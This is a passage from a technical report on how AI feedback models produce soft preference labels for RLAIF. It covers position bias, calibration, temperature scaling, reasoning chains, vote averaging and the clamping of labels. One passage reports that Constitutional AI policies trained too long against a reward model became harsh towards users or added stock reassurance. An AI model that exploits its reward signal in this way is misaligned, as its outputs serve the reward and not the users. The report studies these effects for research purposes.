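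Averaging over both orders also reduces the effect of position bias when the feedback model's preference depends only on position. If a response gets a probability of 0.95 in one order and 0.05 in the other, the average is 0.5, and the reward model learns to score the two responses equally. A hard label from one order would have favoured whichever response was in the preferred position.

Averaging the two probabilities still leaves some bias in the label. If position adds a constant to the log-odds in one order and subtracts it in the other, the example's log-odds of 2.20 and −0.41 imply a constant of 1.30. Without it, the log-odds are 0.90, which is a probability of 0.71. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.65 because the logistic curve flattens near 1. Averaging the log-odds would give exactly 0.71, but this removes the bias only if it has the assumed form.

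Querying both orders doubles the number of queries. Li and colleagues also tested contextual calibration, which requires fewer. This method replaces the content with a placeholder such as "N/A", records which option the model favours, and divides that preference out of every label. The share of Qwen's verdicts that stayed the same when the order was swapped rose from 65 to 74 percent, but Gemma's fell from 80 to 70 percent. A model's preference on placeholder content therefore does not seem to reliably predict its bias on real content.

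### Where the claim of good calibration comes from

Averaging over orders removes one source of error, but the averaged probabilities can still be too high or too low. Kadavath and colleagues, whose results Bai and colleagues relied on, tested pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on large collections of multiple-choice questions. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. It also improved when the prompt contained a few worked examples. Across the tasks in one collection, however, accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated.

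The good results depended on the question format. Replacing one of the options with "none of the above" harmed accuracy and calibration, because even the largest model tended not to choose it. When asked whether a given answer was true or false, the largest model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

One of their tests comes closer to the job of a feedback model in an RLAIF pipeline, which often judges responses from a close relative of itself. They asked models to judge their own answers, which was harder than judging answers from other sources. Without worked examples, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 0.5. The researchers suggest that a model's own answers may lie near its boundary between right and wrong. Worked examples improved calibration much more than they improved the models' ability to tell right from wrong.

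Constitutional AI followed most of this advice, using a pretrained model, lettered options and worked examples for its labelling. Bai and colleagues also checked the labels on an evaluation of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, for which they wrote 217 new comparisons. They designed each comparison so that one response was better, but many were subtle, such as an evasive answer paired with one that was both harmless and helpful. They plotted the 52-billion-parameter feedback model's probabilities against how often they were right and described the result as "reasonably well-calibrated".

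This plot is the paper's most direct evidence that its soft labels could be trusted, but it is limited. Dividing 217 comparisons into ten groups leaves about 22 in each. If the true rate in a group were 0.7, the observed rate would have a standard error of about 0.10, so the plot could show gross overconfidence but not an error of a few percentage points. The evidence is also limited because the comparisons had intended answers, while the training pairs probably included many near-ties.

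### Post-training makes calibration worse

Most language models now used as judges have been through post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence that this can worsen calibration. It compares the calibration of GPT-4's probabilities for options A to D before and after post-training, on a subset of MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects. The pretrained model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but calibration was significantly worse after post-training.

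Yet the two versions did equally well, on average, on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI gave them. If the same holds for preference comparisons, post-training would make soft labels worse while leaving hard labels about as accurate as before. A developer who checked only how often the feedback model picks the right response would not notice that the soft labels had become worse.

Studies differ somewhat on which training stage damages calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and answers, damages calibration significantly, and that synthetic examples with little variety do more harm. RLHF afterwards made little further difference, even over several passes. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found that several open models were poorly calibrated after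 preference training, with DPO producing the worst calibration curves among the methods plotted. Both studies used particular open models and training data, so neither settles the question for commercial assistants. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still describes base models as reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice tasks, and instruction tuning and RLHF as harmful to calibration even where accuracy improves.

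Lee and colleagues' PaLM 2 labellers had instruction tuning but no reinforcement learning. If instruction tuning causes most of the loss of calibration, their soft labels may have been overconfident. The paper rounds the labels before measuring their agreement with human choices, so this measure would not detect overconfidence.

### Temperature scaling and Platt fitting

Miscalibration of this kind is often easy to reduce. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF policies looked very poorly calibrated, but that dividing the log-odds by 2.5 largely fixed calibration on three evaluations. They warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that dividing by a single number can't correct.

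Dividing all the log-odds by one fitted number T is called temperature scaling:

new label = σ(log-odds of old label / T)

With T at 2.5, a label of 0.99 becomes 0.86, 0.90 becomes 0.71 and 0.67 becomes 0.57. Developers choose T by minimising the cross-entropy loss on pairs whose correct labels they know. Setting T to 2.5 also divides every target gap by 2.5. If the reward model fits its labels exactly, this has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying β by 2.5.

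Temperature scaling never moves a probability across 0.5, so it can improve soft labels but does not change hard labels thresholded at 0.5.

Platt fitting adds a second number:

new log-odds = a · (old log-odds) + b

Here a has the same effect as 1/T, while b shifts every label in the same direction. This shift can correct a feedback model that consistently favours the first position. Unlike temperature scaling, it can also change which response is preferred. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, for example, a label of 0.6 for the first response becomes 0.48. Beta calibration fits three parameters, so it can adjust labels near 0 differently from labels near 1.

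All of these methods require labelled pairs, and RLAIF is meant to reduce the need for them. But estimating one or two numbers takes far fewer labels than training a reward model. A larger problem is that a correction fitted on one kind of pair may be wrong for another. If the labelled pairs are clear cases and the training pairs are near-ties, the same temperature T may not suit both.

### What a label of 0.6 can mean

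To fit a temperature, a developer has to decide whether the labels should match the chance that the verdict is correct or the share of people who would agree with it.

Suppose a user asks how much of a common medicine is safe to take, and two responses give different doses, only one of which is correct. The feedback model assigns response (A) a probability of 0.6. Any pharmacist could identify the correct dose, so the 0.6 reflects the feedback model's uncertainty. A model with more medical knowledge would give a label close to 0 or 1.

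Now suppose both responses decline to help with the wifi break-in, one in a single sentence and the other with a paragraph of explanation. Out of 100 people, 60 prefer the short one. Here a label of 0.6 describes a real division of opinion, and a better-informed feedback model would still report 0.6. (Statisticians call the doubt in the medical example epistemic uncertainty and the division in this one aleatoric.)

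An ordinary calibration test that asks one person about each pair can't distinguish these cases. If 100 pairs are labeled 0.6 because the feedback model is in doubt, people will agree with it on about 60 of them, the ones it got right. If the pairs are labeled 0.6 because people are divided, about 60 people will still agree, since each has a 60 percent chance of doing so, and the labels are calibrated either way. Asking ten people about every pair would reveal the difference, because they would be nearly unanimous on the medical pairs and split on the others.

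A feedback model's measured calibration depends on what its probabilities are scored against. If people prefer one response to another by 60–40, a label of 0.6 matches the split exactly. But if such labels are scored against the majority opinion, they are right every time at a stated confidence of only 0.6, which gives a calibration error of 0.4. A model that predicted the split of opinion perfectly would therefore look badly underconfident.

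Both labels of 0.6 give the reward model a target gap of 0.41. In the wifi example, that gap accurately summarizes what people want. In the medical example, it is a reasonable compromise given what the feedback model knows, but the gap should be large in one direction if it is to reflect the true answer. The way to address the doubt in the medical example is to use a better feedback model or have an expert check the answer. The division in the wifi example instead requires a decision about whose preferences the policy should follow.

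### Tests against correct answers

Tian and colleagues tested 14 language models as judges of which response is correct. They used JudgeBench, a set of 350 response pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, each with one objectively correct response and one that is subtly wrong. They compared the judges' stated confidence, the share of 10 repeated verdicts that favored a response, and the probabilities of the option tokens.

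No readout eliminated overconfidence, and whether stated confidence or option-token probabilities were better calibrated depended on the model. For GPT-4o, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.39 with stated confidence, 0.47 with repeated verdicts and 0.45 with option-token probabilities. For the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, the figures were 0.57, 0.67 and 0.66. Mistral-Nemo had a higher ECE with stated confidence (0.74) than with option-token probabilities (0.65).

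With stated confidence, the best judges had much lower errors.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 77% | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77% | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 0.74 |

If a judge is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. If this holds for Qwen3 and GPT-4o, both had an average stated confidence of about 89 percent, although one was right far more often. The stronger judge's lower ECE would then come mostly from its higher accuracy, not from being better at assigning lower confidence to doubtful verdicts.

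The absolute figures should be read with caution. Guessing between two responses would be right half the time, so an accuracy of 20 percent suggests that the scoring penalises something besides wrong choices, perhaps verdicts that change when the responses are reordered. Such a rule would also raise the ECE. JudgeBench is deliberately difficult, too, and judges may be less overconfident on ordinary pairs.

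*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) instead combined verdicts from many unreliable judges into one calibrated probability. Li used between 38 and 174 judges, including language models and reward models, on each of four benchmarks with known answers. Each judge gave only a hard verdict. Li used half of the labelled pairs to estimate each judge's reliability and fit a beta calibration, and the other half for testing.

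In this scheme, a judge with accuracy p has a weight of about log(p / (1 − p)), so a judge contributes nothing only if it is right exactly half the time. A judge that is right 70 percent of the time has a weight of 0.85. One that is right 30 percent of the time has a weight of −0.85, because its verdict, once reversed, is as useful as the first judge's.

After calibration, the full panel had a lower cross-entropy loss than the five most accurate judges on all four benchmarks. The losses were 0.016 versus 0.019 on JudgeBench, and 0.006 versus 0.013 on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Weak judges helped because their disagreement indicated which pairs were difficult. Before calibration, removing weak judges sometimes gave better probabilities.

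The result shows that hard verdicts can produce good soft labels if there are enough different judges and some labelled pairs, but it is less informative about near-ties. A loss of 0.006 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.994 for the correct response, so the panel was almost certain, and right, about nearly every pair. A loss that low would not be possible on preference data where reasonable people disagree.

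### Tests against the share of votes

*Judging with Confidence* compares most of the available readouts on the same pairs, using the share of people who would prefer response B as the target. Collecting many human opinions on thousands of pairs would have been expensive, so Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash vote instead. For each vote, they randomly assigned the model one of seven personas, including a technical specialist, a safety advocate and a champion of concise writing. An "everyday user" had four times the weight of any other persona. The test set had 1,000 prompts with 10 votes each, so a pair with seven votes for response B had a target of 0.7.

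The researchers began with existing readouts from Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, then applied corrections such as temperature scaling. They also trained both models to state better probabilities, in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used 5,000 prompts with 10 votes each and taught the model to write the vote share. Reinforcement learning used 50,000 prompts with one vote each, for the same total number of votes, and a reward based on the Brier score:

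reward = 1 − (stated probability − vote)²

The vote is 1 if it favours response B and 0 otherwise. An answer that a program can't parse scores 0. Although every vote is a hard label, the model gets its highest average score by stating the true share of votes for B. If 70 percent of votes favour B, stating 0.7 scores 0.79 on average, stating 0.5 scores 0.75, and stating 1 scores 0.70.

In the table, MSE is the mean squared difference between a model's probability and the vote share. Agreement is how often the model's verdict matches the majority.

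| Method | Gemma MSE | Gemma ECE | Gemma agreement | Qwen MSE | Qwen ECE | Qwen agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.126 | 0.118 | 78% | 0.182 | 0.185 | 67% |
| Stated after reasoning | 0.107 | 0.087 | 79% | 0.157 | 0.169 | 72% |
| Share of 30 verdicts | 0.122 | 0.137 | 79% | 0.184 | 0.208 | 73% |
| Option tokens | 0.116 | 0.129 | 81% | 0.178 | 0.210 | 74% |
| Option tokens, temperature scaled | 0.084 | 0.083 | 81% | 0.117 | 0.153 | 74% |
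| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.097 | 0.097 | 83% | 0.114 | 0.134 | 83% |
| Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.088 | 87% | 0.089 | 0.102 | 86% |

Among the untrained readouts, option tokens gave the most accurate verdicts, but a probability stated after reasoning was closer to the vote shares. Tripling the number of repeated verdicts from 10 to 30 reduced Gemma's MSE only from 0.125 to 0.122, because extra verdicts reduce sampling noise but not the model's bias.

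Temperature scaling fits only one number, but it achieved about four-fifths of the Brier reward's reduction in MSE on Gemma and about two-thirds on Qwen. It also had the lowest ECE of any method on Gemma, despite the paper's statement that its trained models were consistently better on all metrics. However, temperature scaling could not improve the verdicts. Agreement stayed the same, apart from a tiny change for Qwen, while the Brier reward raised it by 6 points on Gemma and 12 on Qwen.

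Li and colleagues calculated ECE and the Brier score against the majority verdict, leaving out ties, so a model that stated every vote share perfectly would still have appeared underconfident. The MSE better measures their stated aim. The trained models still fell well short of it, because an MSE of 0.076 corresponds to a typical error of 0.28. Noise in a share based on 10 votes accounts for at most 0.025 of that MSE.

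The advantage of reinforcement learning over supervised fine-tuning may come from the data as much as the method. Li and colleagues attribute it to training on ten times as many different prompts. When they trained Qwen with the Brier reward on the 5,000 prompts with 10 votes each, it did worse than when they used 50,000 prompts with one vote each. For the same number of votes, one hard label on each of many pairs was more useful than precise soft labels on a few. A feedback model that supplies option-token probabilities avoids this trade-off, because a soft label takes no more computation than a hard one.

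Training also made the models less sensitive to order. With the Brier reward, each model kept about 90 percent of its verdicts when the order was swapped. Temperature scaling left that share almost unchanged, but it reduced the average difference between the probabilities given in the two orders. This reduction is partly automatic, because moving all probabilities towards 0.5 brings them closer together even if the bias remains.

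The main weakness is that the votes come from Gemini rather than from people. A 6–4 split might mean that the personas had different priorities, as real people do, but it might also mean that Gemini was unsure and its answers varied at random. Li and colleagues intend their probabilities to express division among people, but the vote share also reflects Gemini's uncertainty. A model trained on it learns how Gemini's verdicts vary, which may differ from how people's verdicts vary.

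Two further tests used human judgments. The first used 1,000 pairs from the PandaLM dataset, each judged by three human annotators. The Gemma model trained with the Brier reward agreed with the majority 73 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for GPT-4. Agreement was scored after rounding each probability to a verdict, so it doesn't test the probabilities themselves. The second test used 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' responses, to predict how often voters preferred one version of Gemma to another. The methods' predictions ranged from 31 to 74 percent, and the trained models came closer to the actual figure of 43 percent. An average over 900 prompts can be right even if the individual probabilities are wrong, so neither test shows whether 60 percent of people prefer a response when these models give it a probability of 0.6.

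## Why does written reasoning push the probabilities towards 0 or 1?

Developers often have a feedback model write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, because this tends to make the verdict more accurate. The option-token probabilities then measure how well each option matches that reasoning. Once the reasoning has named a winner, that option's probability is close to 1, even if the options were about equally likely before the model began reasoning.

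### How the reasoning settles the answer

Lee and colleagues elicit reasoning in two steps. To compare two summaries, they first ask the feedback model to explain which is better, and it writes up to 512 tokens. They then append this text to the original question, add the words "Preferred Summary=" and read the model's log-probabilities for "1" and "2".

In one of the paper's examples, the model writes "Summary 2 is better" first and gives its justification afterwards. When it assigns probabilities in the second step, it is therefore mostly reading off a stated verdict rather than judging the summaries. Any probability left on "1" reflects the chance that the model will contradict its own text, not the chance that Summary 1 is better. The model also criticises Summary 1 for a claim it does not make, and accepts that criticism when it assigns the probabilities.

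The prompt is part of the cause because it includes an instruction to pick a winner. When Lee and colleagues added a worked example to the prompt, the model instead scored each summary out of ten for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. For the same pair, the overall scores were 7 and 9, which probably make the verdict almost as clear as naming a winner does.

Bai and colleagues describe the same problem in Constitutional AI. Their chains of thought usually stated which option was better, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated. They attribute this to the reasoning, but for the labels with reasoning they had also switched from a pretrained feedback model to a helpful RLHF model, which wrote better chains of thought. Kadavath and colleagues found that RLHF alone can make option-token probabilities much too extreme. Some of the overconfidence may therefore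 have come from the change of model.

### One chain or the average over chains

A model that samples its reasoning could write many different chains for the same pair. Its overall probability of choosing (A) is an average over all of them:

P(A | pair) = Σ P(c | pair) · P(A | pair, c)

Here c ranges over the possible chains, and each chain is weighted by the probability that the model writes it. A readout after one sampled chain gives only the last factor, P(A | pair, c), for that chain.

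Suppose the feedback model writes ten chains for the wifi pair. Seven end with a probability of 0.99 for (A) and three with 0.01. The average is

0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.70

A verdict can have a probability of 0.70 across many chains of reasoning even though no single chain gives a probability near 0.70. In this example, the variance of the verdict is 0.21. About 0.20 of that comes from which chain the model writes and only 0.01 from the choice of token at the end, so a readout after one chain misses about 95 percent of the uncertainty.

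In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, two chains of thought about the same pair of summaries reach different conclusions. The summaries are of a post about adopted kittens that turned out to have a parasite. The chain sampled at temperature 0 favours Summary 1, while the one sampled at temperature 1 favours Summary 2, partly because it wrongly attributes to Summary 2 a detail about the diagnosis that appears only in Summary 1.

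An extreme probability can be correct. In the earlier example of two responses that give different doses of a medicine, reasoning could help the feedback model work out which dose is right. If all ten chains reached the same answer by sound steps, the average would be 0.99, and the label should be too. But when people are divided 60–40 between two refusals, a label of 0.99 hides the division. A single chain can end at 0.99 in both cases, but repeated chains might distinguish them.

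Skipping the reasoning does not recover the average over chains either. The immediate probability comes from a different prompt, and written reasoning may bring in considerations that the immediate answer leaves out. A model could put 0.55 on (A) without reasoning and still reach (A) in nine out of ten chains.

### What single-chain labels do to the reward model

The effect on the reward model depends on how the feedback model generates the chain. If the chain is sampled at random, its label behaves much like a sampled verdict. In the example, the label is 0.99 seven times out of ten and 0.01 otherwise, so its average is correct but its standard deviation is 0.45. This noise makes each label a poor estimate. If (A) is better in 70 percent of such pairs and a particular chain's verdict provides no further information, single-chain labels have a Brier score of 0.41, compared with 0.21 for the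 averaged label and 0.25 for a constant 0.5.

Lee and colleagues use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token and so writes the same chain every time. The resulting labels are more like thresholded ones. Several similar pairs whose sampled chains split 70–30 could all get a label of 0.99, with a target gap of 4.6, compared with 0.8 for the averaged label. The greedy chain may also disagree with most of the sampled chains, because the most probable first words can lead to a less common verdict.

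Their labels keep some gradation because they average over both orders of the responses. If every chain of reasoning ended near 0 or 1, the average would be near 0.5 whenever the two orders led to different winners. That happened in 18 percent of pairs with their largest model, which reasoned in this test, so about that share of its labels would be near 0.5 and the rest near 0 or 1. These labels would resemble the three-level labels that Liu and colleagues tested, except that the middle level here marks pairs where the order of the responses decided the verdict, which may or may not be the pairs people disagree on.

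Temperature scaling can calibrate single-chain labels on average, but it cannot separate near-ties from clear cases that have the same label. If labels of 0.99 are right 80 percent of the time, dividing their log-odds by 3.3 turns them all into 0.80.

### Reasoning can improve the ranking and narrow the spread

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that reasoning narrows a judge's probabilities. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained to evaluate responses. The test pairs came from RewardBench and MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations with human judgments of the answers.

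The researchers compared two ways of turning a judge's probabilities into a judgment. The mode is the most likely output, which greedy decoding would produce. The mean weights every possible output by its probability. The mean was better in 92 of 120 comparisons. These comparisons reuse the same four judges and two benchmarks, so they are not independent, but the direction is consistent.

The mean of a judge's score distribution can separate two responses that have the same mode. Suppose a judge scores two responses separately, out of ten. For the first, it puts a probability of 0.6 on a score of 7 and 0.4 on 8. For the second, it puts 0.8 on 7 and 0.2 on 6. The mode is 7 for both, but the means are 7.4 and 6.8. If the judge instead reasons first and concludes each time that the response deserves a 7, both distributions put nearly all the probability on 7, and the difference between the means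 almost disappears.

Wang and colleagues found that reasoning reduced the spread of the judges' distributions. When judges scored responses separately and the researchers used the mean of each distribution, judges without reasoning did better in 30 of 40 cases.

The small judges often needed reasoning when they compared two responses directly. Without it, Prometheus's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4 to 33.4 percent. That is well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the model was probably failing to do the task rather than judging badly. Prometheus learned to write feedback before its verdict, which may explain why it depended so heavily on reasoning.

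GPT-4o performed adequately without reasoning, and its results on MT-Bench show the trade-off more clearly. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 85.9 to 87.3 percent but also raised its mean squared error from 0.101 to 0.136. A developer who planned to use hard labels would therefore choose reasoning, while one who planned to use option-token probabilities as soft labels might accept slightly lower accuracy to get better probabilities.

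The accuracy gained from reasoning varies between models. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) finds that Qwen 3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters are clearly more accurate on RewardBench with their thinking mode on than with it off. Bai and colleagues saw a significant improvement in their larger models. Lee and colleagues gained between 0 and 1.4 percentage points with PaLM 2 when they added reasoning to a prompt without worked examples.

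Wang and colleagues generated only one greedy chain for each judgment. Their results therefore show that the probability distribution after a single chain is narrow, but not how wide the average over many chains would be. They also did not train any policies on the judgments.

### Does averaging over sampled chains help?

The obvious way to estimate the missing probability is to average over several chains, a technique known as self-consistency. Lee and colleagues tried this on summaries by sampling 4 or 16 chains, reading the option-token probabilities after each one, and averaging them. The table shows how often the resulting label agreed with the human choice.

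| Reasoning | Sampling temperature | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.4% |
| One chain | 0 | 78.0% |
| 16 chains | 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 chains | 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 chains | 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 chains | 1.0 | 72.8% |

At every temperature, averaging 16 chains was worse than using either one greedy chain or no reasoning. Results with 4 chains were within 0.4 points of those with 16, so too few samples probably doesn't explain this. Lee and colleagues suggest that sampling at a higher temperature produces worse reasoning. They did not report agreement for a single chain at any temperature above 0, so the table does not separate the effect of averaging from that of temperature. Averaging may have raised agreement by less than the higher temperature lowered it.

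This would also reconcile their result with Bai and colleagues' finding that averaging five chains gave a small improvement. An average can be better than a typical sampled chain but still worse than a greedy one.

We learn little about soft labels from either result, because agreement and accuracy depend only on the rounded label. If averaging moved a wrong label from 0.99 to 0.60, it would do a reward model much less harm, but the agreement rate would not change. For this test, Lee and colleagues also kept only pairs where the human rater was highly confident. This removes most of the near-ties, where an averaged probability should differ most from a single chain's.

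Sampling several chains of reasoning per label also costs more. Lee and colleagues estimated that a label from one chain in each order cost about 6 cents at GPT-4's 2023 prices, compared with 67 cents for a human label. Repeating the whole query 16 times would have cost about 91 cents, more than a human label. Prices have since fallen, and processing the prompt only once would save most of the 91 cents, because their prompts averaged 830 tokens and the reasoning only 61. But when a judge writes thousands of tokens, most of the cost comes from the reasoning, so each extra chain costs almost as much as the first. Bai and colleagues recognised that they would need several chains per label to get soft labels directly, and clamped the single-chain probabilities instead.

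### The average can be miscalibrated too

If a false belief or a preference for long responses affects every chain of thought, the chains will all end in the same wrong answer, however many the model writes.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested this on judges that reason before their verdicts. One of its datasets contains about 10,000 pairs of responses with a human preference for each, which makes it closer to RLAIF than tests with objectively correct answers. The paper compared the confidence that the judge states, the share of ten sampled reasoning chains that reach the most common verdict, and a linear probe, which is a simple trained output head that reads the judge's internal state at the last token. The table gives the ECE on the human preferences. The J1 judges are versions fine-tuned for judging.

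| Judge | Stated confidence | Share of ten chains | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Llama 70B | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Llama Scout | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The vote share across chains was well calibrated for the two Qwen judges, but for four of the five Llama judges it was less well calibrated than the stated confidence. On JudgeBench, the plots show vote shares that were too low for Qwen 32B and too high for J1 Llama 70B. A developer therefore has to check the averaged labels against human choices, as with any other readout.

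The probe's results suggest that some of the judge's uncertainty remains in its internal state after the reasoning. The probe reads only one chain, yet it was better calibrated than the stated confidence for every judge in the table, so the internal state evidently contains information about the verdict's reliability that the stated confidence leaves out. Radharapu and colleagues asked the judges to express their uncertainty in words before the verdict, which may have made this information easier to find. They also needed thousands of labelled pairs to train the probe. On RewardBench, where the judges were usually right, the probe was underconfident and often had a higher ECE than the simpler methods.

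Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, report that reasoning judges are noisy when sampled once, and that common ways of combining their votes are inconsistent when a judge can declare a tie. For example, a majority vote is undecided both when (A) gets five votes and the other five are ties, and when each response gets five votes, although the first split favours (A). They instead fit a calibrated model to the votes for (A), (B) and a tie.

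### Longer reasoning and reasoning-trained models

Newer judges often reason at length because developers trained them on problems, mostly in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this training affects how well models predict disagreement among annotators. The study compared DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it with ordinary chat models built on the same base models, which ranged from 8 to 671 billion parameters. Each model stated what percentage of annotators would choose a given label.

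HelpSteer2, one of the five datasets, contains several people's preferences between chatbot responses. On pairs where the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators, the average error was 0.27 for chat models without reasoning, 0.20 for chat models told to reason, and 0.24 for reasoning-trained models. With worked examples in the prompt, the error was 0.28 or 0.29 for all three. Across all the datasets and settings, the reasoning-trained models beat the chat models on divided items only 18 percent of the time, while telling a chat model to reason helped 70 percent of the time.

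So reasoning can preserve information about disagreement if it ends in a percentage instead of a winner. In Li and colleagues' study, the stated probabilities also became more accurate after reasoning, but they were still poor. Always answering 50 percent on these divided pairs would have given an error of at most 0.17.

Ni and colleagues looked at 40 items where DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart differed. In 85 percent of them, the reasoning-trained model assumed that all annotators would apply the guidelines in the same way, whereas the chat model accounted for their different backgrounds. Training on problems with a single correct answer may encourage that assumption.

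Stated percentages were also far more accurate than percentages calculated from ten sampled verdicts, partly because the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label. A model that correctly predicts a 60–40 split among people should give the majority's answer every time, so the calculated percentage would be 100.

Ni and colleagues made models reason for longer by replacing the marker that ends the reasoning with the word "Wait" once or twice. This rarely produced a statistically significant improvement.

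Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found much the same with more recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked the models to estimate population statistics with 95 percent intervals, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44 percent of the time. More effort widened them but did not consistently or significantly improve how often they contained the true value. Some models answered fewer questions at low effort, and the ones they answered tended to be easier, which complicates the comparison.

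Other results are mixed. Hobor and colleagues cite work by Lacombe and others in which larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident, while Ni and colleagues cite work by Yoon and others in which reasoning training improved models' confidence in their own answers. All of these studies except Ni and colleagues' concern questions with correct answers, and none varies the length of reasoning while measuring option-token probabilities on preference pairs. One sentence of reasoning is enough to push the probabilities towards 0 or 1 if it names the winner.

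## What does clamping labels to 40–60 percent do?

Clamping lowers every probability above 60 percent to 60 percent and raises every probability below 40 percent to 40 percent. Bai and colleagues clamped the near-certain labels that their feedback model produced after reasoning, as an alternative that took less compute than sampling several chains of thought for each label.

### What the Constitutional AI paper reports

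Bai and colleagues report that clamping labels to 20–80 percent slightly improved results and that clamping to 40–60 percent improved them further, so they used 40–60 percent for the paper's main results. They write that without clamping, policies learned to give "more extreme responses", but they do not define "extreme" or support the claim with a table, plot or ablation. They list clamping among several strategies that seemed, qualitatively, to make responses better and more diverse.

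The paper treats over-training as a separate problem. Policies trained for too long against the reward model became harsh towards users, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocative prompts. Rewriting the constitutional principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. The two problems may overlap, but clamping evidently did not remove stock phrases. Several responses in the paper's appendix contain the sentence "I'm here to support you", and they come from the policy trained with reasoning, which presumably used clamped labels.

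Crowdworkers in the paper rated the clamped policy slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the policy trained on soft labels without reasoning. This comparison can't isolate the effect of clamping, because the feedback model, the prompt format and the use of reasoning also differed. The paper gives no figures for the comparison that would isolate it, between clamped and unclamped labels from the same chains of thought.

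### Clamping as strong label smoothing

Suppose four labels are 0.99, 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. Clamping changes them to 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. When nearly all labels start close to 0 or 1, nearly all end up at one of these two values, which show which response won but not how confident the feedback model was. Clamping doesn't change labels already between 0.4 and 0.6, but there are few of these when the feedback model reasons before choosing. The exception would be labels averaged over both orders of the responses, because a pair whose verdict flipped with the order would have a label near 0.5.

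This is almost the same as label smoothing, a standard technique that replaces hard labels of 1 and 0 with 1 − ε and ε. Clamping to 20–80 percent corresponds to an ε of 0.2, and clamping to 40–60 percent to an ε of 0.4. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, show what smoothing does to the loss. If d is the winner's score minus the loser's, then

loss = −log σ(d) + ε · d

The first term is the usual loss for a hard label, which falls as the gap grows. The second adds ε for each unit of gap. With ε at 0.4, their sum is lowest at a gap of 0.41.

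The table follows one pair through training. The last column assumes that β is 0.1 and that the starting model is equally likely to write either response. The best policy is then exp(gap / β) times as likely to write the winner as the loser.

| Label | Target gap | Size of the first gradient | Best policy's odds for the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (clamped to 40–60) | 0.41 | 0.10 | 58 to 1 |
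| 0.8 (clamped to 20–80) | 1.39 | 0.30 | 1 million to 1 |
| 0.99 (not clamped) | 4.60 | 0.49 | 10^20 to 1 |

Even the clamped label leads to a policy much more one-sided than a 60–40 preference. If β were 1, the policy's odds would instead be 1.5 to 1, the same as the label's.

Constitutional AI uses a β of 0.001, taken from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. At that value, a reward gap of 0.41 gives odds of about 10^176 to 1, so the best policy would almost never write the losing response, with or without clamping. If clamping made the policies less extreme, it must have done so by changing what they learned before training stopped.

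### Why might it have helped?

Bai and colleagues do not test why clamping improved their policies. At least four explanations are possible. The arguments for and against them here are this report's own analysis, which draws on experiments that did not involve clamped labels.

Clamping can improve calibration. If the verdict is right only 65 percent of the time, a label of 0.99 is badly overconfident, and 0.6 is much closer. This may matter for the policy, since *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that policies inherit the miscalibration of their rewards.

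Calibration can fully explain the order of Bai and colleagues' results only if the feedback model's verdicts are wrong on about three pairs in ten or more. If every label has the same confidence, 0.6 has a better Brier score than 0.8 only when the verdicts are right less than 70 percent of the time. With cross-entropy loss, the threshold is 71 percent.

That is plausible if "right" means agreeing with an individual human rater, but less so if it means choosing a response that is better by design. In Anthropic's earlier work, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63 percent of comparisons. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites about 73 percent agreement among OpenAI's labellers. On an older set of 221 comparisons where one response was better by design, Anthropic's models were right well over 90 percent of the time, although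 those pairs were probably easier than two responses from the same policy.

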